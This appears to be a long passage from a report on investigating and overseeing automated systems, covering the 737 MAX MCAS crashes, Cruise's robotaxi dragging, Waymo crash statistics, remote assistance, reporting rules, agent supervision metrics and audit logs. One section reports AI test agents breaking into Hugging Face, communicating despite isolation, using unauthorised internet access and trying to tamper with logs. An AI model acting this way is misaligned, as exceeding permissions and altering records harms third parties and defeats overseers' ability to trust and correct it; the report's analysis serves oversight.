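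Because Boeing assumed that pilots would cope with an unwanted activation, it classed the failure as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A "major" failure did not require the detailed analyses that trace the effects of single faults. Those analyses could have drawn attention to the system's reliance on one sensor. The risk was foreseeable, because Boeing's records contained 25 false or unexplained stall warnings on 737s over 17 years, mostly due to failures of these sensors. That is only about one in every 10 million flight hours, but a large fleet flies that many hours quickly.

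Boeing's simulator tests were also easier than the real emergency. They covered stabiliser movements of up to 0.6 degrees, the original limit for MCAS. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit at low speeds to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations could move it to the end of that range. Boeing never simulated a movement of 2.5 degrees, or a faulty sensor that would set off other alarms at the same time. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to correct each one fully.

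Boeing did not add the higher limit to its safety assessment of the stabiliser. It briefed the FAA's flight-test staff and updated a different document, but KNKT thinks the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. Boeing also proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training, because it worked in the background and pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The FAA agreed. The alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which this one didn't have.

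On 10 March 2019, just over four months after the Lion Air crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's investigators blamed repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a faulty sensor reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing comments that Ethiopia had left out of its final report, arguing that a bird had probably knocked off part of the sensor. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* adds that the NTSB also considered the crew's response, their management of engine thrust and the airline's training critical factors.

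The NTSB also objected to the finding that pilots lacked documentation, because Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every MAX operator four months before the crash. If so, missing information explains less of the second accident than of the first, which weakens the idea that a few pages in a manual would have been an adequate safeguard. Airlines worldwide stopped flying the MAX for 20 months while Boeing and regulators changed the aircraft, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*.

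### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fortune (2024) reports that the car ran her over and stopped, then started to pull over with her trapped underneath. It dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision. It then misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*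 says the car also failed to detect where the woman was and misjudged its own position.

Pulling over can be a sensible fallback after a minor collision, because a stationary car in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But here the choice of fallback depended on software that had just lost track of a person, and no driver was there to get out and look under the car before it moved. In this case, a safer rule would have been that when a car hits something it cannot identify, it must stay where it is until a human has checked. That rule would also leave more lanes blocked after harmless bumps.

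Cruise had video of the dragging, but this did not ensure that regulators learned about it. In meetings the next day, staff tried to show officials a 45-second recording. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that connection problems kept them from sending all of it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed Cruise's dealings with regulators, found that staff did not mention the dragging aloud, even though officials had trouble seeing that part of the video. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that the firm also said the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead officials.

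Cruise says that California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging in its meeting with the department. Axios reports in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) that the chief executive later resigned and Cruise dismissed nine other executives.

Cruise chose and paid both investigators, which affects how much their findings can establish. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors. Cruise also published Exponent's analysis with parts redacted. Press summaries can add further errors. The blogger Luu read five news stories about the Quinn Emanuel report and suspected that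 the writers of four had not read it.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The tests had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had noticed agents using unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant those observations were. The tests were meant to help OpenAI decide which safeguards its models needed, but they harmed another company because they were run with too few safeguards. A developer therefore needs to make a safety case for a dangerous test before running it, just as it would for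 a product. The logs allowed investigators to reconstruct the incident in detail. METR (2026), an independent evaluator working with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another. But the first transcripts OpenAI supplied were incomplete, and the company filled the gaps only after the investigators pointed them out. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the agents remained active until 19 July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that agents tried to tamper with logs. Developers therefore need to store records where the systems under test cannot change them.

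### Time, information and control

People had very different opportunities to intervene in these four cases:

| Case | Time to intervene | Available control | What people lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 2 to 4 seconds | Brakes and steering | Attention and an early alarm |
| Lion Air 610 | More than 7 minutes | Cut-out switches | Knowledge of MCAS |
| Cruise | Between the stop and the pull-over | None for a driver, as there was none | Someone to check under the car |
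| OpenAI | Several weeks | Ending the tests | An understanding of the early signs |

More time did not make a successful intervention more likely. The Lion Air crew had at least a hundred times as long to respond as the Uber driver would have had if she had been watching the road. They worked hard throughout, but they were trying to diagnose a system they had never heard of. They already had suitable switches but did not know that this was the moment to use them, so a faster stop button would not have helped.

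Opaque machine learning also played a smaller part than one might expect. Better insight into Uber's software might have helped engineers understand why it kept reclassifying the woman. But they could already have read the rule that discarded her earlier positions, and the company had deliberately chosen to hold back braking. Anyone with the full specification of MCAS who knew about the faulty sensor could have predicted the nose-down commands almost exactly.

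In three of the cases, someone had useful knowledge that did not reach the people who needed it. Uber's trainers prepared drivers for pedestrians whom its software could not anticipate. FAA flight-test staff heard about the higher MCAS limit, but flight-control specialists may not have. At OpenAI, one team saw the warning signs and another handled the consequences. Applying Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would expose such gaps.

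The choices that removed protection had understandable reasons. Uber wanted fewer false alarms and no interference between radars, Boeing wanted to avoid extra training, and pulling over keeps a robotaxi from blocking the road. A reviewer who asked only whether each choice had a good reason might have approved them all. A more useful question would have been what would protect people if the remaining safeguard failed. At Uber, that safeguard was one person watching a usually uneventful road.

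### Hindsight, near misses and missing comparisons

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the decisions that led to the accident look worse than they did beforehand. Uber's braking delay is an example. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking caused any of these, but an engineer reading that record in early 2018 could reasonably have worried more about braking too often than too little.

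It is also easier to correct software for a known accident than to prevent an unknown one. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, its revised software started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. This shows that the new software could handle one situation that its developers had studied closely. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop.

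Investigators usually arrive only after serious harm, although near misses can provide the same information. The Lion Air flight on the day before the crash was a near miss. Its captain reported disagreements in the speed and altitude readings but not the shaking control column or the use of the cut-out switches. He sent a report to the airline's safety department, but it arrived outside office hours, and the department did not process it until the next day. The aircraft took off again early that morning. KNKT says the incident should have led to its own investigation.

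The same problem arises with AI agents, whose failed or harmless attempts to get round restrictions may never become public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. This would give investigators more cases and let them study some before anyone gets hurt. But companies would still decide what to log, and those that log incidents most thoroughly could look the most dangerous.

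Even a perfect investigation of one accident has no comparison group. The NTSB can show that a lone safety driver failed to watch the road, but not how much more often lone drivers miss a hazard than crews of two. To estimate that, researchers would also need to know how many hours lone drivers and two-person crews had each driven without a crash. Similarly, one accident in which pulling over caused harm does not show that pulling over is worse on average than stopping in the lane.

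The dispute over the Ethiopian crash is so hard to resolve partly because nobody can repeat the flight with a crew that is better trained but equally surprised. The closest comparison is the Lion Air flight whose crew found the cut-out switches in time. But an engineer had told that crew about the aircraft's recent faults and the new sensor before they took off, so their success does not show what an unprepared crew could have done.

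## Data from vehicles and agents in use

Fleet data can provide the comparison that an accident investigation lacks, but only if researchers know how far the vehicles drove as well as how often they crashed. Among American robotaxi companies, only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for this. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with nobody in the driver's seat.

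### Waymo's own figures

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash regardless of fault, and an injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference | 95% range |
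|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% | −79% to −85% |

The ranges allow only for chance in Waymo's own crashes, not for uncertainty in the figures for human drivers. Waymo's researchers estimate those figures from police crash records and annual mileage in the counties where its cars drive. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Police never hear about an estimated 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate.

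This correction affects the number of people estimated to have avoided injury more than it affects the percentage reduction in the injury rate. Waymo announced in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injury. Without the correction, that figure would be about 510, while Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate.

### The insurance institute's comparison

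In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published an independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same four urban areas.

Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers usually have to report only crashes that cause injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those. The researchers therefore read each company's crash descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known name. For Waymo's driverless cars, they answered "yes" or "maybe" in 64 of 372 cases. Those 64 crashes give a rate of 1.28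 per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, with a 95 per cent range of 60 to 75.

The result depends heavily on this sorting. If the researchers had counted all 372 crashes, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human rate. But Waymo would match the human rate only if about 203 of the 372 crashes were reportable, which is more than half, and the researchers classified 17 per cent as reportable.

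A mistake that large seems unlikely, though the count may be slightly low. Across all companies, the police were involved in 16 per cent of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged unreportable, 42 per cent of the "maybe" cases and 68 per cent of the "yes" cases. They think this shows that their method was conservative, but those percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 crashes they counted as reportable.

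The companies also write the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the same kind of federal reports. For 512 crashes, a field separate from the description named a police agency. In 237 of these, the description did not mention the police and the model classified the crash as unreportable.

The two comparisons differ most for Austin, but Teoh and colleagues counted only two Waymo crashes there. The next largest difference is for San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, its largest reduction in that category. Teoh and colleagues found only 35 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds there, their smallest reduction in any city with a reasonable sample. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable may be responsible.

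The choice of area probably also contributes to the difference. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, where human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark concentrates on the streets its cars use and is 6.71, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's method reflects its actual driving more closely, but outsiders can repeat the IIHS method more easily. Both support the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less than average human drivers, but neither percentage is precise enough to quote as a fact about the technology.

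### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver may be too low a standard for automated vehicles. Teoh and colleagues point out that human crash figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a fleet safe. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent-model cars driven by people. This comparison is tougher but still includes careless drivers. The UN rules require automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human, which none of these figures measures directly.

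Another objection is that robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang found that 28 per cent of the driverless crashes he compared injured someone, against 66 per cent of human crashes. When he counted only occupied robotaxis, the figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. His comparison covers how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo reasonably replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes are also down by 82 per cent.

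The results also provide little information about other companies, since most do not publish their mileage. Jang avoided this problem by comparing types of crash instead of rates. In rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Excluding Waymo, the dominant company, the figure was 14, but the range was 0 to 45, so Waymo's rivals may be as good as Waymo or much worse.

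Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion about whether Waymo's driverless cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo's cars had none in the IIHS study, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes. Over 271.3 million miles, the same human rate would produce about six. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category but does not list them separately, saying it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It could still publish the number and let readers see the uncertainty.

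### School buses and the limits of an average

Waymo's low crash rate means that a city would probably have fewer injuries if its cars replaced average human driving, but it doesn't show whether the next car will stop for a school bus. According to Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association wants people to judge these vehicles on data from millions of miles, not on a single viral video. That is sensible for judging average safety, but a video can reveal a fault that a car will repeat whenever the same situation arises, even if the fault has not yet caused a crash.

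American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus shows its flashing red lights. In autumn 2025, cameras on buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars failing to stop at least 19 times. Passing a bus rarely causes a collision, so these incidents would hardly have changed Waymo's crash statistics. The company updated its software in November and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which required only a software change.

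The school district kept recording violations after the update, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) still listed repeated failures to slow or stop for school buses among the reasons for scrutiny of Waymo. By then, Waymo had also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway driving because cars had driven through construction zones at speed.

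The bus cameras were useful because they measured the behaviour directly. They revealed the fault and showed within weeks that the first repair was inadequate, whereas a change in the injury rate might have taken years to appear.

### Remote assistance

One of the January violations had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car stopped and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on.

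Robotaxis send questions to a remote assistant when they encounter something unusual, such as a blocked lane or an officer directing traffic. The assistant can answer or suggest a route, but the car still steers and brakes itself. A remote driver operates the vehicle from a distance. Federal crash reports do not distinguish between the two roles, as Teoh and colleagues complain, so investigators can't tell from the database which kind of help a car had. California's new rules define both roles, and *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* lists licensing and training standards for the people who perform them.

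A company also has to decide how many assistants to employ, and the average number of requests is a poor guide. Suppose each of a city's 1,000 robotaxis asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The cars send about 17 requests a minute, enough to keep eight or nine assistants busy. If 24 are on duty, they can answer 48 requests a minute, and cars seldom wait.

Then the traffic lights fail, and each car requests confirmation after every 10 minutes of driving. The company needs about 48 assistants to keep up. With only 24, the queue grows until the cars still moving send just 48 requests a minute. At that point, 480 cars are moving and 520 are standing still, and each car waits about 10 minutes for every 10 minutes it drives.

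The staffing level in this example is realistic. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

San Francisco had such a failure on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But some cars first sent requests for confirmation, and there were so many requests at once that answers came late. Stationary robotaxis added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

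The outage followed the pattern in the example, but the number of crossings is not enough to test the arithmetic. That would require knowing how many requests the cars sent and how long each answer took. Waymo's assistants serve several cities, so those covering quieter places could have helped with San Francisco. If all 70 assistants had answered only the 1,000 cars in the example, they would have kept up. The backlog suggests that requests came faster, took longer or reached fewer assistants.

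Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example, if cars asked for help on only one in five occasions, requests would fall to about 20 a minute, and the original 24 assistants could handle them. This is much cheaper than employing twice as many people for a rare emergency. But it also removes a human check at unusually confusing junctions, so the company needs evidence that the cars judge them well on their own.

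### What companies have to report

Most public information about these crashes exists because of a 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Companies must report crashes in which the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. Since June 2025, the property-damage threshold for reporting has been closer to the one for human drivers. Future comparisons with human drivers should therefore require less sorting of crashes, but regulators will see fewer minor collisions that could warn of a serious fault.

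The order does not require companies to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues want monthly mileage by location, separated into driverless and supervised operation. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Europe publishes even less. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, Avenoso (2026) writes that reports of system failures and near-collisions go to national authorities, which keep them confidential.

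From 2014, California required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report disengagements, which are occasions when the automation switches off or a safety driver takes over. The reports were an attempt to measure problems before they led to crashes. Journalists often used them to rank companies by miles per disengagement, although the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) warns that the reports are not designed for such comparisons.

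A company looks worse if its drivers take over at the first doubt than if they wait. It can also improve its disengagement figure by testing on empty roads. The definition of a disengagement was also open to interpretation. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, covered technical failures and takeovers required for safety, but officials later said companies also had to report precautionary and routine takeovers. The reports excluded vehicles in commercial service under a deployment permit, which carried most public passengers.

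In California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, officials conclude that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". New rules, which the department approved on 28 April 2026 according to Zhou (2026), in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, replace them with several measures:

- **System failures** count only when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. The industry asked for this measure. On a narrow reading, it could miss a takeover from software that is working as designed but has misjudged a pedestrian, as Uber's did in Tempe.
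- **Immobilisations** are stops from which a driverless vehicle needs human help to move. They would make a repeat of the December power cut visible in the data.
- **Hard braking**, as the department described it in February, means losing at least 3 metres per second of speed while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. It counts only on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, yet almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less.

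Companies must report mileage and crashes. According to the California DMV, each vehicle in commercial service needs a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and companies must keep the data for three years. These recordings help investigators trace a crash, but not a near miss or an incident in which a car illegally passes a school bus. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and Inside Global Tech says the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. Emergency officials can order a fleet to leave an area within two minutes.

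Some of the requirements are easy to meet. A company that wants to change the operating conditions in its deployment permit must usually drive at least 25,000 test miles. By the rule of three, vehicles that complete that distance without a crash could still have a crash rate about 30 times that of human drivers. The test miles can reveal obvious faults, but the company has to argue for safety mainly from other evidence in its safety case, which it must describe to the department.

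The federal government plans to regulate the behaviour of autonomous vehicles more directly. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA will ask for comments on "behavioral competencies" for these vehicles and on tests to measure them. The agency aims to finish before the end of President Trump's term. A test with a stopped school bus could reveal a fault that doesn't show up in crash statistics.

NHTSA has proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. Jonathan Morrison, who leads this effort, has complained that emergency crews do not bring extra people to drive robotaxis out of the way. If vehicles have no manual controls, those crews will depend even more on prompt remote help.

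### How people supervise AI agents

Companies that run AI agents can count how often people approve or interrupt an agent's work, but unlike vehicle makers, they have no police records to compare their data with. Anthropic did such a count in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), mainly for its programming agent, Claude Code. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed automatically.

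New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between one human message and the next.

Anthropic infers that people move from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This could be better supervision. People who have to approve hundreds of harmless commands may stop reading them, and watching the overall direction may help them notice that the agent has misunderstood the task. Anthropic later reported that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. The rate might be that high because most requests were harmless, or because people were approving them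 without reading.

Experienced users interrupt 9 per cent of turns and beginners 5 per cent, but this rise is weaker evidence than it seems. If an experienced user's turns last three times as long as a beginner's, the experienced user interrupts less often per minute of work. Long turns did become longer between October 2025 and January 2026, when the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Experienced users may also choose different tasks, and people who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

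An interruption also doesn't show that the person stepped in soon enough. A programmer can undo a bad edit after ten minutes, but the head of the research group can't take back an email once it has been sent. Counts of approvals and interruptions leave out the errors nobody noticed, so they can't show whether supervision works. A company could test this by planting known errors in test tasks and counting the errors that people catch before any damage is done.

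The agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. This resembles a robotaxi's call to a remote assistant and has the same weakness, since an agent that doesn't recognise its mistake won't ask.

Developers can replace some approvals with an automatic check. Anthropic built one for Claude Code that blocks actions it classifies as going beyond what the user wanted, but it missed 17 per cent of a small set of real cases. The check is a clear improvement for users who approve everything by reflex, but users who read each request carefully might do better without it.

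A more promising approach is to ask for approval only where a mistake would be hard to undo. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, about 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, though Claude itself made that judgement. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would need approval for about four of them, few enough for a person to read each one properly.

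## Audits of documents and logs

Investigators can use counts of crashes and interruptions to see how often these events happen, but to explain a particular action they have to trace it back through the developer's records. A complete set includes the requirement, the data, the training run, the model version, the test result, the release and the event log. The records also have to refer to one another, because a company can keep all seven and still not know which test result belongs to which model.

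### Tracing a failed stop

Suppose the pavement robot hits a small girl in a yellow raincoat on a wet afternoon in November. She was standing still, and the robot's safety case claims that its detector reports any standing person from 2 metres away. The company's investigator starts with the event log and works backwards. With invented details, she might find the following:

| Record | What it shows | What she can't tell without it |
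|---|---|---|
| Event log | The detector first reported the girl at 0.6 m, and the stop command reached the brakes 0.1 s later | Whether the detector or the brakes failed |
| Release | The robot was running release 31 | Which software to examine |
| Test result | The detector found 196 of 200 toddlers at 2 m and needed 190 to pass, but only two of the 200 wore raincoats | Whether the team had tested for this danger |
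| Model version | Release 31 contains detector 12, and the company still has a copy | Whether the detector would miss her again |
| Training run | The team trained detector 12 in August, starting from detector 11 | Whether the fault is new or inherited |
| Data | 9 of 60,000 pictures of people show a child in a raincoat | What might have caused the fault |
| Requirement | "Any standing person, toddlers included", with no mention of clothing or weather | Whether the detector fell short of the requirement or the requirement was incomplete |

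According to the event log, the brakes were not at fault. The robot travelled 0.15 metres before they acted, which left 0.45 metres between it and the girl. It needs 0.75 metres to stop from full speed, so it hit her at just under 1 metre a second. The requirement covers any standing person, but the detector could miss 10 toddlers in 200 and still pass the linked test, and someone must have chosen that number.

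The worst gap in this case would probably be a missing model version. If the team overwrites each detector when it trains the next one, the investigator can run the recording only through detector 13. If detector 13 detects the girl, the investigator still won't know whether the team has fixed the fault or the new detector just happens to detect her in this coat.

The investigator can also follow the chain in the other direction. Once she suspects that raincoats are the problem, she can look up which robots carry detector 12 and keep those off the streets when it rains, without stopping the rest of the fleet.

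### Recorders and action logs

Most new cars contain an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and steering around a crash. The data helps investigators reconstruct what a driver did, but not what an automated system detected. For that, they also need the sensor data, the list of objects the software identified, its planned path and a record of whether the human or the software was in control.

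A robot with four cameras that each produce 5 megabits a second records about 9 gigabytes an hour, so 30 such robots working ten hours a day would produce 2.7 terabytes a day. Companies therefore tend to save only the moments around a trigger, and the choice of trigger determines which incidents are saved. If the trigger is a jolt, a robot that rolls gently over someone's foot may leave no recording. If the trigger is a person detected within half a metre, nothing is saved when the detector misses someone.

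Mismatched clocks can also mislead investigators. If the clock in the camera's computer ran 0.3 seconds behind the one in the brake controller, the log would show the stop command arriving 0.4 seconds after the detection instead of 0.1. The investigator might then blame the connection to the brakes.

A useful action log for an agent contains the instruction, each tool call and its result, the model version and any human approval. The results are easy to leave out. If the office agent's log records only that the agent checked the calendar, nobody can tell whether the calendar listed the student's slot as taken.

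In *DUCTILE*, Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) set out stricter rules for an agent that prepares load data for strength calculations on a jet-engine part. They tested the agent on a realistic case at the manufacturer GKN Aerospace. Its language model reads the company's written procedure, plans the steps and writes code to process the data, while verified programs do the engineering calculations. Engineers must be able to trace every output file to the step that produced it, with a record of the time, the inputs and a checksum, a short code that shows whether the file has been altered. They must also record the versions of the model, prompt and tools, and repeat the tests whenever one of these changes.

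In the test case, the new load data arrived in imperial instead of metric units, and an ordinary script could have processed it without reporting an error. When the agent's code is stored next to the data, an engineer can check where the agent converted the units. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests showed that such records are reliable only if the agent can't change them.

### Replaying a run

An investigator who reruns an agent to see whether it repeats a mistake can get a different result. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues explain that a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then samples one. Suppose the office agent declined a student's request, but had a 30 per cent chance of declining and a 70 per cent chance of asking the head of the research group. If an investigator reruns the request once, the agent will probably ask. Even with ten reruns, there is about a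 3 per cent chance that it never declines (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03).

An agent is less likely to repeat the same sequence of choices on a longer task. If it has a 95 per cent chance of making the same choice at each of 20 steps, it repeats the whole sequence only about 36 per cent of the time.

Inputs can also change between runs. A calendar slot that was taken last week may be free today, so the agent accepts the meeting it previously declined. The investigator can replay the robot's original video, but only up to the point where the new software acts differently. If the new software brakes earlier, the rest of the video shows the view from a robot that kept moving. From then on, she needs a simulator, which has its own inaccuracies.

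A third cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it added from left to right, because it would round 100.4 down each time. If it added the two small numbers first, it would round 100.8 to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a large neural network adds very many numbers, and its chips split the additions among many processors, which may combine their results in a different order each time. The differences are usually too small to matter, but occasionally they move a detector's score across the threshold for reporting a person, or change one token in an agent's reasoning and therefore what the agent writes after it.

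Developers can reduce variation between runs of a model by storing the inputs, fixing the starting value for random choices and making the chips add in a fixed order, though the fixed order may slow the chips down. A simpler measure is to store the model's outputs as well. Playing back the stored outputs shows what the agent did, and running the model repeatedly shows how likely it is to do the same again.

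Pradas-Gómez and colleagues accept different routes to a correct result, but ask that engineers be able to attribute any difference between runs to a cause. Their agent produced correct results in ten independent runs, which is encouraging. As with repeated driving tests, though, ten successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in four.

### From a record to an explanation

Even an exact playback of the robot's log shows only that the detector missed the girl until she was 0.6 metres away, not why. The nine raincoat pictures suggest an explanation, but the investigator has to test it, for example by changing the coat's colour in the recording and running detector 12 again. If the detector now finds the girl at 2 metres, the colour mattered. If it still misses her, the cause may be the hood, the wet pavement or a drop of water on the lens.

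An agent's written reasoning looks more like an explanation, but it can leave out what actually influenced the decision. The investigator can test the reasoning in a similar way. If the agent wrote that it declined the student's meeting because the slot was taken, she can free the slot and see whether the agent still declines.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Companies usually keep their logs private, so outsiders depend on published documents. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which describe where the data came from, how people collected it and what it is suitable for. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) lists the nine sections of a model card, which include intended uses, training data, ethical considerations and performance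 for different groups and conditions. A card with these sections for the robot's detector would give separate results for toddlers and for rain, and the team might have noticed from an empty row that they had no results for toddlers in rain.

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model or agent, its tests and its known risks. Ideally it covers the whole product, including the tools and permissions around the model. Researchers used the term in 2022 for automated decisions in public policy, and AI companies now use it for the safety reports they publish with major models.

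The largest study of model cards is *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). It covers 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022, of which 32,111, or 43 per cent, had a card. These accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. A program searched each card for keywords to see which sections it contained:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
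|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they had made a model far more often than they described where it fails. Software wrote about 85 per cent of the few sections on environmental impact automatically while training the model. Developers could probably automate much of the robot's trace chain in the same way, since version numbers, dates and test scores already exist in digital form, but a model's limitations are harder for software to work out.

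These figures cover hobbyists and students as well as companies, and they are best treated as a historical record because they predate almost every model in use today.

### Whether documentation changes what people do

Liang and colleagues also tested whether detailed model cards affect how often users download a model. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared the change in these models' downloads, from the three weeks before to the three weeks after, with the change for 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 2.2 per cent for the 26 models in the first batch, about the same as for the comparison models, and by 29 per cent for the 16 models in the second batch, with a 95 per cent range of 11 to 48.

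The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because the holiday also fell within three weeks of the second upload and should have affected the comparison models too. In any case, more downloads don't show that people used the models more carefully. A good card might reduce downloads, because some people would learn from it that the model is unsuitable for them.

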